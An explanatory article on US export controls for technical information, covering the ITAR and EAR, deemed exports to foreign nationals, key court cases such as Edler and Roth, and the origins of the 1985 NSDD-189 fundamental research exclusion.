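# Export controls on technical data and the fundamental research exclusion

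## How US law controls technical information

US export controls on technical data limit who may receive certain technical information that is not secret. If an engineer in Ohio emails the production drawings for a missile part to a colleague in Germany, US law treats the email as an export, much as if she had shipped the part itself, and she needs a government licence before she sends it. She also needs a licence to share the drawings with a German citizen at the next desk, because the rules count this as a "deemed export" to Germany.

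Rules this broad would make ordinary science very hard, since American laboratories employ people from all over the world and publish what they find. The rules therefore contain a large exception that mostly exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The exception follows a policy that the Reagan administration set out in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under that policy, such research should be unrestricted unless national security requires control, in which case the government should classify it.

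### Classification, licensing and grant conditions

The government can restrict technical information in three ways: it can classify the information, require an export licence for it, or attach conditions to research funding. Each method has a different legal basis and binds different people.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets designated officials classify information that the government owns, produced, commissioned or otherwise controls, if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They classify it as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how severe the damage would be, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. Someone who works out the same information privately, with no government money or data, ordinarily falls outside the order. However, nuclear weapons and patents have their own secrecy laws,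 and how far those laws apply to private work is contested.

Information subject to export licensing remains unclassified, and Americans may read it, use it and discuss it among themselves. The restriction applies when someone passes it to a foreign person. For individuals, that broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident, or protected refugee or asylee.

Grant conditions are part of an agreement and bind only those who accept it. An agency that funds a project may require the researchers to submit papers for review before publication, keep foreign nationals off the work, or protect the results as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to safeguard. A university can refuse the money, but if it accepts and then breaks the terms, it can lose the award.

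People can be imprisoned for trying to export unclassified information. George Arthur Posey, of Costa Mesa, California, bought unclassified military manuals from the government and resold them to contractors. The Los Angeles Times' *Conviction Upheld in Illegal Export Case* reported that a federal appeals court upheld his 1987 conviction, four-month prison term and $12,000 fine for trying to export manuals on jet and transport aircraft engines to South Africa. His lawyers had argued that the Freedom of Information Act put the manuals in the public domain.

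### The State and Commerce regimes

Two departments run export licensing, each with its own statute, regulations and list. (CFR is the Code of Federal Regulations, where agencies' rules are collected by title and part.)

| | ITAR | EAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full name | International Traffic in Arms Regulations | Export Administration Regulations |
| Agency | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, State Department | Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department |
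| Statute | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Text | 22 CFR parts 120–130 | 15 CFR parts 730–774 |
| List | US Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
| Items | Military | Civilian, dual-use and some lesser military |
| Controlled information | "Technical data" | "Technology" |

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President designate the "defense articles" and "defense services" that make up the Munitions List. Anyone in the business of making or exporting them must register with the State Department, and exports require a licence unless an exemption applies. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), a legal opinion written for the State Department, traces the technical data rules to this power, noting that the office that licensed arms had traditionally also regulated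 information about how to make or use them.

For years, the Commerce Department's rules, the EAR, had a weaker legal basis. Their original statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired, and presidents kept the EAR in force by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Yi-Chi Shih, prosecuted for exporting microwave chips without a licence, argued that keeping the rules in force this way was an improper use of presidential authority. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the argument (Justia, *USA v. Yi-Chi Shih*, 2023). By then Congress had passed the 2018 Act, which gives the EAR a standing statutory basis.

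The Commerce Control List has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, which run from nuclear materials through electronics, computers and sensors to aerospace and propulsion. Each category has five groups: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that begins with its category number and group letter. In 9E003, for example, the 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion and the E for technology. An entry with a 6 after the letter, such as 9A610, belongs to the "600 series", which holds military items that the State Department used to control or that appear on an international munitions list.

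An exporter cannot tell from an ECCN alone whether she needs a licence. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology, nuclear nonproliferation or anti-terrorism. She checks these against the destination on the Commerce Country Chart, and if the chart shows a control, she needs a licence unless an EAR licence exception applies. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012) put national security and anti-terrorism controls on the whole of entry 9A001, which covered certain aircraft gas turbine engines, and added a missile technology control only for those engines that also met the terms of entry 9A101. The wording of entries matters a great deal, as in Shih's case, where a trial judge had acquitted him on one count because of how the judge read three words, "rated for operation", in the entry for his chips.

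Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry on the Commerce Control List fall into a residual category called EAR99, which includes most ordinary consumer goods and much routine industrial know-how. EAR99 items can go to most countries without a licence, but they need one for embargoed countries, recipients on a government blacklist and forbidden uses such as work on weapons of mass destruction.

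### Penalties

Under both regimes, the maximum criminal penalty is $1 million and twenty years in prison for each wilful violation, according to Stony Brook University's guidance for researchers. Under the ITAR, exporting technical data without a required licence is unlawful regardless of intent, but only wilful violations can be punished criminally.

The State Department's *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment* (2025) set the maximum civil penalty under the ITAR at $1,271,078 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Under the EAR, the maximum is $374,474 or twice the transaction value, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. These amounts normally rise every January, but they did not in 2026 because a government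 shutdown had stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data used in the adjustment formula. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using the 2025 figures.

Debarment may matter more to a defence contractor than financial penalties. Lexaris' *Violations and Penalties*, a reprint of the ITAR's enforcement part, sets out a policy of barring anyone convicted under the Arms Export Control Act from ITAR-regulated activity for three years, after which reinstatement is not automatic. Under the same part, the State Department encourages companies to report their own violations and may be more lenient with those that do. Civil cases often end in a negotiated consent agreement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Company to Pay $20 Million to Settle Export Violation Charges* describes one in which the State Department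 alleged that a US company had sent technical data to Germany and China and exposed it to its own foreign employees. The number of violations can rise quickly in such cases because each unlicensed transfer can count separately.

### What counts as technical data or technology

The ITAR defines technical data in section 120.33 of title 22, which writing from before a 2022 renumbering usually cites as 120.10. According to the eCFR's *Technical data*, the definition mainly covers information "required" to design, build, operate, test, service or alter a defense article, in forms such as blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans and instructions. It also covers classified information about defense articles, defense services and 600-series items; information under an invention secrecy order (a government order that keeps a patent application secret); and software directly related to defense articles.

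The section excludes from technical data general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". It also excludes information in the public domain, which is defined separately, basic marketing information on what an item is for, and general descriptions of a system. A brochure that gives a missile's purpose is therefore not controlled as technical data, but instructions for aligning the missile's seeker are.

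The EAR definition, in section 772.1 of title 15, has a similar structure. It defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* adds that this information may take any form, including speech and what a visitor can learn by looking. On its own, the definition would cover a huge amount, because almost any engineering knowledge is necessary for producing something. A second definition, of the word "required", limits the control.

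The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces the rule that the Commerce Control List controls technology "required" for the development, production or use of listed items. "Required" refers only to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels ...". The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates this with an imaginary product that is listed only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A manufacturer who knows production methods A, B and C can reach 399 MHz at most. With methods D and E as well, she can reach 400 MHz, so only D and E are "required". The entry does not control A, B and C, even though she also needs them to make the faster product, because they are not enough to reach 400 MHz without D and E.

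Textbook principles fall outside the Commerce controls for the same reason. Designing an advanced engine requires the laws of heat conduction, but so does designing a toaster, so those laws are not peculiarly responsible for anything on the list. Most textbook principles are also published, and the EAR separately exclude published information. The ITAR explicitly exclude such principles.

In 1996 a federal district court in California considered whether the ITAR exclusion was clear, in a suit brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel (1996) found that the definition of technical data and the public domain exemption were clear enough, but that the academic exemption was impermissibly vague. A first-year course in thermodynamics plainly qualifies for that exemption, but it is much less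 obvious whether a method taught in three doctoral programmes does. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the regulation still uses the phrase "commonly taught".

The word "required" also limits the controls much less for military items. Many civilian entries on the Commerce Control List set a numerical threshold, such as a frequency or an accuracy, and the exporter can ask which knowledge gets a product past it. Entry 9A610.a, for military aircraft, has no such threshold. Its controlled characteristic is that the aircraft is specially designed for military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security concludes that any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" is therefore required technology, "regardless of significance".

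### United States v. Edler Industries

The courts dealt with the breadth of the ITAR definition as early as 1978. Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm, had agreed to give a French company technical assistance and data on tape wrapping, a way of building up parts by winding strips of material. The State Department refused Edler's applications for export licences, saying the export would go against US policy. Edler had started work on the contract while the applications were pending, and it continued after the refusal. A jury convicted both the company and Vernon Edler. According to Circuit Judge Ely's appeal opinion, the company was fined $25,000 and Vernon Edler received a two-year sentence, suspended on condition that he spend ten weekends in a jail-type institution.

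Edler argued that technical information is speech, and that the First Amendment does not let the government require a licence before someone speaks. The Ninth Circuit left the regulations in place but read them narrowly to avoid conflict with the First Amendment, and sent the case back for a new trial under that reading.

According to the Justice Department, the narrow reading limits the regulations in two ways. Technical data must be "significantly and directly related to specific articles on the Munitions List". If information could have both peaceful and military uses, the rules apply only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court held that, under this reading, the regulations control the conduct of helping foreign enterprises obtain military equipment and expertise, and do not interfere with protected speech.

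The Justice Department agreed with this result in 1981 and compared it with the law of conspiracy. If one person agrees to help another rob a bank and gives him the information he needs, the First Amendment protects neither the agreement nor the information. The department recognized that the comparison was imperfect, because robbing a bank is a crime, whereas the French firm was doing nothing that US law forbade, and Congress has no general power to outlaw engineering in France. It still thought the government's strong interest in keeping sensitive technology from spreading justified regulating Americans who help with such work.

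*Edler* involved a contract between the speaker and the firm that would act on the information. In its opinion, the department warned against extending the "reason to know" test to every speaker who might realise that somebody abroad could put his words to a dangerous use. It called the licensing requirement presumptively unconstitutional for people with no connection to a foreign enterprise. In a footnote, however, it suggested that the court might have been too generous to exporters in one respect. A foreign firm that learns a sensitive technique keeps the ability to use it later, so there was "a respectable argument" that the government could require a licence for this kind of direct help even where the firm had no present plan to make arms.

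*Edler* therefore remains a real limit, but its scope is uncertain. The current Section 120.33 does not repeat the court's test about intended use, so someone who read only the regulation would not learn of it. The regulation does state the public domain limit, and judges can instruct juries on it. The Ninth Circuit upheld Chi Mak's conviction for attempting and conspiring to export a defense article, and Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Mak* (2012) notes that the trial judge had properly told the jury that information in the public domain cannot be technical data.

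### A turbine blade under both regimes

A turbine blade in a jet engine sits in gas hot enough to melt it, so manufacturers cast the blade as a single crystal of alloy, which resists slow stretching under load, and run cooling air through fine passages inside it. Suppose an American engineer wants to send three documents to a colleague at a company in France: a textbook chapter on heat transfer and two process sheets for casting blades, one for an airliner engine and one for a fighter engine.

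She needs no licence for the chapter. Under the ITAR, it consists of general engineering principles commonly taught in universities, and it is also in the public domain because the book is published. Under the EAR, it is published, and nothing in it is peculiarly responsible for the performance of any listed item. However, the ITAR also require licences for defense services, which include helping foreign persons design or produce defense articles. If she helped a missile design team in France apply the chapter to their engine, the State Department could require a licence for that help, even though anyone may buy the book.

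Commerce controls the airliner sheet, which contains details that textbooks leave out, such as furnace temperatures, the speed at which the mould leaves the hot zone and the inspection limits for stray crystals. Entry 9E003 covers technology required to develop or produce certain high-performance gas turbine parts. These include single-crystal blades whose alloy has a stress-rupture life (the time a sample lasts under load before it breaks) of more than 400 hours at 1,000 °C and 200 megapascals. If the blade meets that threshold, she needs a licence for France and for almost every other country except Canada.

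The word "required" also applies to the individual steps in the sheet. Steps that any precision foundry uses, such as making the wax pattern and building the ceramic shell around it, are like methods A, B and C in the 400 MHz example. The settings that produce a single crystal with the controlled strength are like D and E. She could in principle send only the ordinary steps without a 9E003 licence, although they might not be very useful to the French company.

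If the blade is an older design that does not reach the threshold, the sheet probably falls under 9E991 instead. That entry has only anti-terrorism controls, so she could send the sheet to France without a licence. Controls on a finished product can also be lighter than those on the knowledge needed to make it. A certified civil airliner engine generally comes under 9A991, which also has only anti-terrorism controls. An airline in Brazil can therefore usually take delivery of the engine without a licence, but its engineers would need one to receive the recipe for the blades.

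The fighter sheet falls under the State Department's jurisdiction. Category XIX of the Munitions List covers military gas turbine engines and includes high-pressure turbine blades specially designed for them. A sheet with the settings for casting one of these blades is technical data because it is information required for the production of a defense article. No Country Chart applies, and she needs a licence or another State Department approval for any country, including France, unless a specific exemption fits. For China, the department would refuse as a matter of policy. *Edler* would not help her much, since the sheet relates directly to a listed article and she knows what the blade is for.

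A bracket made for a fighter engine but not listed on the US Munitions List would normally be a 600-series item, and the Commerce Department would control the unclassified technology for making it. Blades that military and civil engines share are harder to classify. Under both the State and Commerce rules, a part can fall outside the definition of "specially designed" if an equivalent part, with the same function and performance, is already in production for an item outside the relevant controls. Two sheets with identical furnace settings can therefore need licences from different departments, and the engineer cannot tell which from the settings alone. If she is unsure, she can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal ruling on which regime an item belongs to.

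## Deemed exports to foreign nationals

Section 734.13 of the Commerce rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, defines "export" to include "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Section 120.50 of the State Department's rules does the same for technical data. Both departments call this a deemed export. The engineer with the turbine blade documents would therefore need the same licences if her French colleague moved to Ohio on a work visa and read the process sheets there.

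The engineer needs a licence to share the information with her colleague only if she would need one to send it to the colleague's own country, so the rule does not ban foreigners from controlled work. If the blade were the older design under 9E991, her colleague could read the sheet without a licence, because she could send it to France without one. She would still need State Department approval to share the fighter sheet.

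An engineer on a temporary visa is a foreign person whatever the type of visa, even after ten years in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms in a Q&A for exporters that her employer no longer needs a deemed export licence for her once she becomes a permanent resident (green card holder). The definition in the eCFR's *Foreign person* also covers organisations, including foreign governments and their diplomatic missions, so briefing an embassy in Washington can be an export.

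### What counts as a release

Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing. Section 120.56 of the ITAR has equivalent provisions for technical data.

The requirement that the inspection reveal something dates from 2016. Earlier rules listed visual inspection of US-origin equipment by foreign nationals without this condition, as in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012). When Commerce rewrote the definition, it explained in the Federal Register (2016) that seeing an item briefly is "not necessarily sufficient" to release the technology for making it. A visitor who walks past a casting furnace probably learns nothing controlled, but one who stands at the control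 panel long enough to note the temperatures and the speed of the mould probably learns controlled technology.

Commerce also explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release. Suppose a foreign systems administrator has permission to open a folder of controlled drawings. Until she opens it, nobody has exported anything. The State Department took the same position that September, also in the Federal Register (2016). According to Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer*, this was a notable change, because the department had long treated theoretical access as an export. State added that if the foreign person does open the files, whoever gave her access is the exporter. (Whether a foreign person's access to an AI model can be a release is a harder version of the same question.)

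State also confirmed that a foreign person in the United States may handle a defense article, such as a missile part, without a licence, provided that handling it reveals no technical data and she does not take it into an embassy.

Passwords and decryption keys, which the regulations call "access information", have their own provisions. Under the EAR, a person needs authorisation to share a password if she knows that doing so will lead to an unlicensed release. The ITAR are stricter and require authorisation to give a foreign person a key that can unlock encrypted technical data, even if the recipient never uses it. This is in some tension with State's position on theoretical access, since an unused key gives only potential access.

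Under both regimes, sending or storing unclassified files abroad is not an export if they have end-to-end encryption of a specified strength and are not deliberately stored in certain restricted countries. Access to the files in encrypted form is not a release either.

The Commerce definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code". Programmers write source code as readable statements, and a compiler turns it into object code, which the University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes as machine-readable instructions for the processor. Commerce treats source code as technology for this purpose. A programmer who reads it can see how the program works and adapt it, but someone with only the object code can run the program without easily seeing how it works. A German employee in Ohio can therefore use a controlled simulation program at work without a licence,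 even when she would need one to read its source code.

This exception is fairly narrow. Sending object code out of the country is still an export, and Commerce clarified in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2023) that its restrictions on sharing passwords apply to object code as well as source code. The ITAR have no matching exception, because their definition of technical data includes software directly related to defense articles. Commerce defines the export of encryption software separately, in section 734.17, which covers transfers inside the United States only when the recipient is an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country. Giving encryption source code to an ordinary foreign colleague in the United States is therefore not a deemed export.

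### Which country the release goes to

Many researchers have held more than one citizenship, and the EAR and the ITAR treat them differently. Under the EAR, the release is an export to the country where the person most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residency, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains. Under the ITAR, it is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or is currently a permanent resident.

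Suppose an engineer, Mei Chen, was born a Chinese citizen, became a Canadian citizen in 2015 and gave up her Chinese citizenship. She now works on a temporary visa at the Ohio company that makes the turbine blades. The airliner sheet comes under 9E003, which does not require a licence for Canada, and the fighter sheet comes under the ITAR.

| Mei Chen's status | Airliner sheet (EAR) | Fighter sheet (ITAR) |
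| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese citizen on a US visa | Export to China, licence needed | Export to China, refused as a matter of policy |
| Canadian citizen, formerly Chinese, on a US visa | Export to Canada, no licence needed | Export to Canada and China, refused as a matter of policy |
| US permanent resident | Not an export | Not an export |

As a Canadian, she can read the airliner sheet on her first day but not the fighter sheet. Once she gets her green card, she can read both, even though her knowledge, relatives and opinions haven't changed.

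The Commerce test can also disadvantage a foreign national. If a Canadian engineer became a permanent resident of China and then took a job in Ohio, her employer would have to treat a release to her as an export to China, even though she was still a Canadian citizen. Permanent residency is also hard for employers to establish, because countries define it differently. Commenters on the definitions proposed in 2015 raised this problem, and Commerce agreed in its 2016 notice that the point had merit but left it for a later rule.

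In its 2016 notice, the State Department confirmed that renounced citizenships count. Country of birth does not count by itself unless being born there made the person a citizen. When an exporter asked how far it had to look into an employee's past citizenships, State set no standard and said it would weigh the relative culpability of everyone involved.

In 2022, the State Department proposed to stop counting former citizenships. It had concluded from experience that a former citizenship should not automatically turn a release into an export to that country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*. The law firm WSGR noted that the proposal would not have fully aligned the two regimes, because the ITAR would still have counted every current citizenship. The ITAR would have treated Mei Chen as only Canadian, but it would still have counted both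 citizenships of a colleague who had kept both passports. Lexaris's text of section 120.50 still included former citizenships in early September 2026.

### United States v. Roth

The best-known criminal case about deemed exports involved John Reece Roth, a specialist in plasmas (electrically charged gases) at the University of Tennessee and a minority owner of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company that worked for the US Air Force. The *Government's Trial Brief* (Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie) describes two contracts that the company held between May 2004 and June 2007 to design plasma actuators as flight controls for a small drone. These devices use electrodes on the surface of a wing to charge the surrounding air and push it, which could steer an aircraft without moving flaps. The company subcontracted part of the research to Roth's university laboratory.

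Roth let two foreign graduate research assistants, one from China and one from Iran, work with the project's data. He also took project data on a trip to China, as Courthouse News reported, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled. In 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, exporting defense articles and services without a licence, and wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

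The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the convictions in Martin's opinion, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011). One question was whether the Munitions List could cover laboratory data about an unfinished technology. According to FindLaw's *US v. Roth* (2011), the court held that the data and a component fell under Category VIII, which covers military aircraft, because the project's final goal was to use the actuators in military drones. The early stage of the research did not protect Roth because the Air Force had already decided what the research was for.

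The other main question was intent. Roth argued that his violations of the Arms Export Control Act were wilful only if he knew that the technology was on the Munitions List. The court held that he needed to know only that the export was unlawful. It also held that the trial judge did not have to give the jury a separate instruction on ignorance of the law.

Other appeals courts had divided on this point. Burns (2011), an export lawyer who followed the case, wrote that the First, Second, Third and Fourth Circuits agreed with the Sixth, while a 1987 Eighth Circuit decision appeared to require knowledge that the item was on the list. The Supreme Court declined to hear Roth's case (Export Law Blog). Three years later, the Fourth Circuit reaffirmed its view in the case of Brian Bishop, a State Department officer who had tried to ship rifle and pistol ammunition from Alabama to Jordan. Davis and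 McVey (2014), in *Fourth Circuit Holds That Defendant Can Be Guilty of Criminal Violation*, reported that prosecutors did not have to show he knew the ammunition was a regulated defense article.

A professor who honestly does not know that a licence is needed has therefore not committed a crime under the Act, though the State Department can still impose a civil penalty. A warning from a university's export control office is evidence that he knew. Roth had received such a warning, had a military sponsor and had travelled to China, so his case is a poor guide to how a jury would treat a professor in a more ordinary laboratory.

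### Evidence on whether the rule works

Nobody knows how many unlicensed releases take place, because a conversation at a whiteboard, unlike a shipment through customs, leaves no record. Most of what is known about the rule comes from government auditors, and much of it is old.

In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Commerce Department had approved 822 deemed export licence applications in fiscal year 2001 and rejected three. Commerce also screened visa applications from abroad to find people who might need a licence, but it did not screen thousands of applications from foreigners already in the United States who wanted to change to a work visa. That gap has narrowed since 2011, when employers petitioning for certain skilled-worker visas began having to certify whether the worker's job requires an export licence.

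In a 2004 report, the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended two changes to the deemed export rules. The first was to base licensing on country of birth instead of most recent citizenship, so that people from countries of concern could not avoid the rules by becoming citizens of a country subject to fewer restrictions. The second was to change "and" to "or" in the EAR's definition of "use", which is operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Many entries control technology for the "use" of equipment, and Commerce reads the definition to mean that information must cover all six activities to qualify. With "or", showing a foreign student how to operate a controlled machine could have required a licence.

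Commerce asked for comments on both ideas in March 2005. Universities and companies objected strongly because research laboratories contain many controlled instruments that foreign students operate every day. Commerce withdrew the proposal in May 2006 and kept the word "and". It also continued to consider only a foreign national's most recent citizenship or residency, a policy it wrote into the regulations in 2016.

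It also set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, whose final co-chairs were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Sean O'Keefe, a former head of NASA. The committee reported in December 2007 that the rule no longer served its purpose and that Commerce should replace it. Its members thought that so much advanced research now happened abroad that the United States could not keep large areas of knowledge to itself, and would hurt itself by trying. They wanted to control a much shorter list of technologies and to assess each foreign national more fully, considering country of birth, past residence and present activities. Commerce did not adopt this plan as a whole, and the basic rule remains in force.

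In 2006, GAO found that Commerce and State had not properly assessed how exposed university research was, and that universities relied heavily on the fundamental research exclusion. In 2020, it visited nine universities and found that some had gaps in how they assessed their own risks, and that the two departments' guidance did not deal well with questions specific to universities. Commerce may be moving away from helping with such questions. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

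These findings show that the government administers the rule unevenly. They are much weaker evidence on whether the rule keeps technology out of foreign hands. Three refusals out of 825 decisions could mean that few of the foreign nationals were dangerous, that companies did not apply for doubtful ones, or that reviewers could not tell who was dangerous.

### Arguments for and against the rule

Supporters of the rule argue that people can take technology out of the country by remembering it. A process sheet omits much of what skilled foundry workers know, and an engineer who has spent two years casting blades could rebuild the process in their home country without carrying any documents through customs. If licensing covered only shipments and emails, a foreign manufacturer could get the same knowledge by placing an employee at a U.S. foundry.

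Critics reply that the rule covers only some of the people who might take knowledge abroad. Once Mei Chen has her green card, she can read the fighter sheet and later move to Shanghai. It would still be illegal for her to share what she knew there, but very hard for the US government to find out. Many of the people the rule does cover never leave. National Science Foundation surveys have long found that most Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates in science and engineering are still in the country five years later. These points weaken the case for a broad rule more than for a narrow one, because even a delay of several years may be worth the trouble for a few military techniques.

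Critics also object that nationality is a poor measure of risk, because an American can sell secrets and a foreign citizen may have no ties to the government that issued her passport. Commerce already looks beyond nationality for some employees of companies abroad. Section 734.20 of the EAR lets a foreign company share technology it lawfully holds with certain employees from third countries, and one way to qualify is to screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under US arms restrictions. Under the same section, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access".

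Defenders answer that an employer can check a passport in minutes, but few employers are equipped to investigate someone's loyalties, and many would fall back on prejudice. They say nationality only decides who needs a licence, and officials consider the individual when they review the application. This defence is reasonable for the Commerce test but weaker for the ITAR's treatment of former citizenships. State has proposed dropping that treatment, and WSGR notes that it can put companies in Europe, Canada and Australia in conflict with local anti-discrimination law.

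The last objection is that licensing may drive away talent. A company that has to wait months for a licence may hire someone else, and a good engineer who cannot see half of the project may take a job in Toronto or Munich, where she can help a competitor. Defenders point out that fundamental research is mostly exempt, that much ordinary industrial know-how is EAR99, and that Commerce has historically refused very few applications. But the refusal rate doesn't count people whom employers never considered because a licence looked like too much trouble. Visa limits, salaries and security clearances also affect hiring, so it would be difficult to estimate how many people the licence requirement excludes, and the size of the loss remains a matter of judgement.

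## The 1985 directive on fundamental research

The exception for fundamental research grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s over whether the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American university laboratories. President Reagan settled the dispute, at least formally, with NSDD-189, a two-page directive he signed on 21 September 1985.

### Pressure on universities and scientific meetings

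By 1980, US intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet Union was running an organised effort to acquire Western technology, and officials had begun to apply export rules to scientific conferences. That February, the Commerce Department warned the organisers of a small California meeting on bubble memory, a type of computer storage, that they might need licences to admit Soviet-bloc scientists. The organisers withdrew those scientists' invitations. In August 1982, shortly before an optics symposium opened in San Diego, Defense Department officials objected to many planned talks, and speakers withdrew more than a hundred unclassified papers.

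In January 1982, Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that scientists' wish to publish freely was bound to conflict with the government's need to keep some information from adversaries. He said a fair balance would be hard to find. The speech, which Dale Corson quoted in *What price security*, set off a wide debate. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reports that the Pentagon's research chief, Richard DeLauer, worked with the president of the National Academy of Sciences to set up a panel on the question. Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, chaired it.

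### The Corson panel's findings

The panel heard from Inman, the Defense Intelligence Agency, an FBI analyst of Soviet affairs, and academic cryptographers such as Martin Hellman and Ronald Rivest. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security*, appeared in September 1982.

The panel agreed with the intelligence agencies that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. However, it "was shown no documented examples" of serious losses that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The National Academies report lists the more important routes as legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trading by companies and individuals, and transfers through third countries. The panel also doubted that Soviet weapons designers could make quick use of American papers,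 because the designers were conservative about new science and Soviet secrecy separated them from the researchers who would understand the papers best.

An obvious weakness of this evidence was that the panel could examine only the losses that the agencies had detected and chose to describe. An idea picked up at a seminar is harder to trace than a smuggled machine tool. The panel acknowledged that the lack of documented cases did not mean the Soviet Union wasn't trying, and that a substantial volume of information had no doubt passed through open channels. But it concluded that universities were a minor source of damaging leaks compared with all other sources.

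The panel was more worried about know-how, the practical skill that a visiting researcher can learn in the laboratory but rarely from a published paper. It thought the danger was growing in fields such as microelectronics, where university laboratories had started to develop manufacturing steps as part of their research. The furnace settings for a turbine blade are an example of the "recipes" it had in mind.

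For most research, the panel recommended what it called "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by doing better science. Secrecy keeps results from adversaries, but it also keeps them from American researchers who could correct or build on them. The panel's example was the transistor. Information about it circulated freely in the early 1950s, and American electronics and computing companies later led the world. The panel accepted the risk that adversaries would read American findings too, because it thought American industry could turn new science into products faster than Soviet industry could. The argument is therefore weaker against a rival that is equally good at manufacturing.

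### The grey area

The panel did not propose a simple choice between open and classified research. It thought that most university research should be open and that some should be classified, but that a small "gray area" between them might need lighter restrictions. Under its recommendations, the government could restrict university research only if the work involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

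- The technology is advancing quickly, and basic findings soon lead to practical uses.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

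These conditions exclude many fields of research. Work on monoclonal antibodies (identical antibodies from a single line of cells) was moving quickly in 1982, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamics had clear military value, but the field was mature, and new results were unlikely to help the Soviet Union soon.

If a technology met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the panel would have allowed two restrictions, both written into the research agreement. Suppose the Navy funded a university laboratory in 1983 to develop a new way of etching microchips. The agreement could keep citizens of named countries off the project, but it could not keep them out of the building or the professor's lectures, or require the university to watch them. It could also require the professor to send a paper to the Navy at the same time as she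 sent it to a journal. The Navy would have 60 days to ask for changes, which she could refuse. To stop publication, the Navy would have to classify the work.

The panel added that the government should keep a regular count of these restrictions. It recommended that officials not use the ITAR or the EAR for grey-area research that the government funded, because a contract term gives a researcher notice before she starts and a chance to negotiate. It also considered a voluntary scheme under which cryptographers sent their papers to the National Security Agency before publication, but thought this was unlikely to work in other fields.

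In his foreword to the National Academies report, Frank Press, the academy's president, warned that success in turning its principles into government practice was "by no means assured". The Defense Department was already considering a contractual right to review manuscripts in sensitive fields. In 1984 the presidents of Stanford, MIT and Caltech told the government that their universities would not accept terms that gave it power over publication of unclassified research. The department dropped the idea, and that October DeLauer adopted a policy of controlling fundamental research by classification. Even so, The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report*, published in February 1985, described security restrictions in American classrooms and laboratories.

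NSDD-189 applied a policy much like DeLauer's to the whole government. The directive cites the Corson study, so Reagan's advisers knew about the grey area when they left it out.

There were reasonable arguments on both sides. Classification is hard to apply to university research because most universities refuse classified work or do it only off campus. An agency worried about one step in a manufacturing process may have to choose between losing the best research group and having no control at all. But an agency that classifies research has to arrange clearances and secure rooms, and may lose that research group, so it has a reason to classify sparingly. Adding a clause to a grant agreement takes almost no effort, and officials who are unsure about a project could add one just in case.

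### The text of the directive

The White House directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), has a short statement of purpose, a background section and one paragraph of policy.

The directive defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons. Applied research therefore qualifies, even if it has an obvious military use, as long as scientists normally publish work of that kind. The definition does not mention how dangerous the results might be.

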